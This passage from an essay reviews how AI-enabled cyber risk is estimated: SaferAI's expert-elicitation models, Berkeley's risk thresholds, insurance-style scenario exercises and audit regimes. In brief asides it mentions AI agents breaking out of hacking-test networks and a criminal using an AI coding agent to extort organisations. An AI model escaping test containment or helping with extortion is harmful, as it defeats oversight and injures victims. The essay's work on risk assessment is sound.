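The most detailed estimates come from SaferAI, a research organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success to get the expected damage per year.

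Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI help raises these figures to 120 groups, 12 attempts, 7 percent and $1.2 million, the expected damage more than doubles to about $121 million, although no single figure rose by more than 40 percent.

The SaferAI team first used security companies' reports, police data and case studies to estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI. It then asked what each would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The team combined the answers using Monte Carlo sampling.

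Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each made about 50, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, and revised them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. A system able to solve every task in both benchmarks generally raised it further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

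### What an independent reviewer could find

The Lewis group could judge the 1975 reactor study because the group had a year to work, access to the whole report and members who disagreed with one another. SaferAI's models are easier to follow than that study because the paper describing them states its assumptions, gives the experts' reasons and includes one full model without AI.

A reviewer would soon ask why AI reduced the expected damage from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Some of the simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the way the simulated experts described their uncertainty also contributed to the reduction.

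The model calculates an average from three numbers,

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose an attack without AI would most likely cause $1 million in damage but could cause anything from nothing to $20 million, with an average of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $2 million, which makes the average $1.2 million. The most likely damage rose by 20 percent, but the average fell by 70 percent because the expert's range leaves out the worst cases.

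Reviewers can check whether a model's estimates move in a plausible direction without waiting for a catastrophe. Florida's reviewers reject hurricane models in which sturdier buildings suffer greater losses. A similar rule for AI would require that a more capable system not lower the estimated risk without a good explanation. The simulated experts' estimates broke that rule several times, although the way the benchmarks ranked tasks by difficulty may partly explain this.

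A reviewer could also examine flaws in the human estimates. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should give a wide range, but the correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine.

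Reviewing a developer's own estimate would be harder. Ziosi and colleagues want risk models to combine usage records, incident reports, capability tests and uplift studies. Developers hold most of the usage records, so a reviewer who sees only a published summary can check the arithmetic but not whether the developer counted suspicious users properly.

### A second estimate of the same risk

SaferAI had both the human and the simulated experts estimate the ransomware risk. For the chance of completing each step of the attack, the simulated estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. The simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by up to 70 percent. These differences multiply, so if all three quantities are half as large, the expected damage is an eighth as large. In the full model, the increase in risk based on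 the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

This disagreement is concentrated in quantities with no upper limit, which shows researchers where to look for better data. The close agreement on probabilities is less informative because both groups started from the same figures for a world without AI, used the same benchmarks and followed the same list of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the system whose Cybench score defined current AI ability, so it was partly estimating the danger of its own skills.

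It is not clear which group was closer to the truth. The team approached 43 experts, and the nine who accepted may worry more about AI than those who declined. A proper second analysis would use different experts and new starting figures produced without reference to SaferAI's. Murray and colleagues say the experts who checked SaferAI's figures may have stayed too close to them because they saw finished models.

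### Are the rival models really rivals?

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach and illustrate it with phishing. They recommend Bayesian networks, which SaferAI also uses. These are diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables feeding into it, so the steps of an attack need not be treated as independent.

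The drawback is that the number of probabilities grows quickly as causes are added. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Jackson and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems in their workshop paper. SaferAI keeps the number small by asking experts only how likely each step is, given that the previous step succeeded.

The Berkeley researchers do not yet have a full set of risk estimates to compare with SaferAI's. They also cite SaferAI's work as a demonstration of the method and want to develop it further. Both groups rely on reports from security companies, and Jackson and colleagues warn that these companies may exaggerate threats to increase demand for their products. As with hurricane models fitted to the same storms, agreement between the two groups' estimates would do little to rule out an error in the shared data.

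An earlier study by Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues would make a better comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study drew on more than 12,000 real incidents and measured how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in an attack. SaferAI instead estimated how much AI raises the chance of completing each step, with the largest increases for getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. The two are not fully independent, since SaferAI based its list of attack types partly on the earlier study. But if the steps that AI makes much cheaper are also the ones it makes much more likely to succeed, that would be better evidence than agreement between two panels of experts.

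The Berkeley paper also suggests ways to validate a network. Reviewers could check whether it includes all the important variables, whether specialists find it plausible, and whether its results match those of other tests, such as exercises in which people try to misuse the AI system. These are reasonable checks on how the network is built, but the last one only compares one proxy with another.

The paper's most demanding check is whether the network would have predicted real attacks, such as one in 2025 in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. But modellers already know about that attack, so a fair test would need forecasts written in advance, like those for California's earthquakes.

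### Requirements that need no probability

Outside reviewers can sometimes check fixed safety requirements instead of judging a probability. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, compared five industries and concluded that all of them combine such requirements with estimates of likelihood.

| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A reactor must survive listed accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe | Core damage frequency |
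| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ranking hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Finance | A bank must withstand a severe recession that its regulator describes | Estimating the chance of large losses |
| US Navy submarines | Builders must supply verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight | Studying new hazards, such as lithium-ion battery fires |
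| Cybersecurity | Analysts score the severity of known software flaws | Estimating yearly losses in dollars |

The comparison is convincing for the first four industries. It is weaker for cybersecurity, because nobody has to act on a severity score. The submarine programme differs most from the others. It rejects probabilistic estimates for certification because nobody can verify them.

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both kinds of rule, and that some harms are so severe that their probability "must" be zero. They acknowledge that developers cannot currently guarantee this, partly because developers do not know why their systems behave as they do. They therefore call for research into AI systems that could be proved safe.

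Even a proof that a system meets fixed requirements would not make the probability of a catastrophe zero, because such requirements guarantee safety only under the conditions they describe. An aircraft that can climb with one failed engine may still crash if two fail, and a reactor that survives a broken pipe may not survive a tsunami.

Rules are still easier for an outsider to check. Suppose a rule says that AI agents in hacking tests must have no connection to the internet. An inspector can try to reach the internet from the test network without knowing how often an agent would try. The inspector doesn't have to understand the AI system either, since the rule applies to its surroundings. A rule like this could prevent some of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026, but it wouldn't stop criminals from misusing a released model.

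### Underwriters and invented catastrophes

Another proposal adapts a practice from the US terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to calculate their losses from hypothetical attacks. Its 2024 exercise described a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and specified the street corner and wind direction.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same for AI. An agency (a government body, an insurer or a charity) would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and underwriters would estimate how often to expect it and how much it would cost. The agency would add the result to its total, publish both, and begin another story. The writers and underwriters would be independent of each other, which seems wise because people who have worked out a disaster in detail may come to think it more likely.

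Suppose underwriters imagine a disaster that they think would happen once in 500 years and cost $50 billion. It adds $100 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who relies on past events and informally allows for only a fifth of this risk will underestimate the loss by $80 million a year. Repeating the exercise reduces the number of disasters that nobody has thought of.

In their calculation, Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these errors average out to zero. If every underwriter thinks the disaster is five times rarer than it is, the true addition is $500 million, and asking more underwriters will not correct the error. They acknowledge that there is no "reality check" until a catastrophe happens.

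Detailed stories also make frequencies hard to estimate, because an attack as specific as a bomb at one street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular morning has practically no chance of happening. Underwriters therefore have to decide which similar attacks each story represents. If two stories represent overlapping groups of attacks, adding their frequencies counts some attacks twice. The terrorism exercise avoids both difficulties because it requires only an estimate of the loss.

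An insurer selling cover against AI disasters also needs to know how often they happen. In January 2026 Verisk, which builds catastrophe models and drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers can exclude a risk without estimating it, which is attractive when expert estimates differ by a factor of ten. They also have reason to fear many claims at once, since thousands of customers may use the same AI system. But the clauses apply to ordinary claims too, so they are not evidence that insurers have calculated the catastrophic risk and found it too high.

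Cyber insurers have pushed for estimates in dollars, according to Touzet and colleagues. A leading method multiplies the frequency of attacks by their cost, much as SaferAI does. Its users often assume that the inputs are independent and that extreme losses are very rare, which can lead them to underestimate losses in the worst years.

### What the rules ask outsiders to check

Florida's approval process combines published standards, a fixed version of each model and a team of specialists whom the vendor does not choose. No government approves AI risk models this way, and current rules mostly cover what developers do rather than whether their estimates are right.

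Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to model severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also agree to have independent evaluators test their most advanced systems, with some exceptions. These tests can check a system's hacking score, but not the risk estimate based on it. An outsider could also confirm that a company had built a risk model without learning whether the model's figure for the number of attackers was ten times too low.

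California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems, requires developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Jackson and colleagues. An inspector could check whether a developer had set a threshold and acted when a system crossed it. But a threshold based on test scores can be set at the wrong level, and complying with it will not reveal the error.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditors of internal controls usually check whether a company follows its own procedures. They would need a much broader assignment, and different skills, to judge whether a predicted frequency of attacks was reasonable.

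Procedural checks still have some value. If an auditor finds that a developer changed its risk estimate just before a release without recording why, the auditor has good reason to distrust the estimate.

### Four objections

Developers can object that a full review would expose commercial secrets. For AI, it could also help attackers by revealing the step where criminals most need help. Florida's closed sessions are a reasonable precedent, but they leave the public relying on the reviewers' word. One compromise would be to publish the model's structure, the ranges and the reviewers' conclusions, and keep the dangerous details confidential.

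There are also very few qualified reviewers. SaferAI needed people who understood both AI and cybersecurity, and fewer than a quarter of those it approached agreed to take part. Researchers at SaferAI wrote the models, the method and the comparison of industries, so much of the published work that reviewers would judge comes from one group. Using AI models to fill the gap would be a mistake at this stage because the simulated experts' totals were far from the human experts' totals.

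Payment is a harder problem because an auditor hired by a developer can lose the next contract by being too critical. Much of that pressure would go away if the developer paid but a regulator chose the auditor. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which independent experts audit the developer's model and a regulator compares the result with a limit set in advance, but they don't say who the auditors should be.

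The last objection is that standards written now could lock in immature methods. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss this for safety cases, which are documents that use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to use. They criticise a proposal to turn such arguments for AI into fixed standards, because a safety case should change throughout a system's life. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality that approves a decision already made.

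This is a good argument against prescribing one formula for AI risk, but a weaker one against requiring developers to explain how they reached their estimates. Florida revises its hurricane standards every two years. AI standards would need revision more often, but they could require each estimate to name the exact AI system it covers, give ranges as well as best guesses, and include a forecast that someone can check within a year. Murray and colleagues give an example of such a check in their methods paper. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly records of harm show no effect, its builders should review it. Records of cybercrime are poor, but an error that large should still be visible in them.
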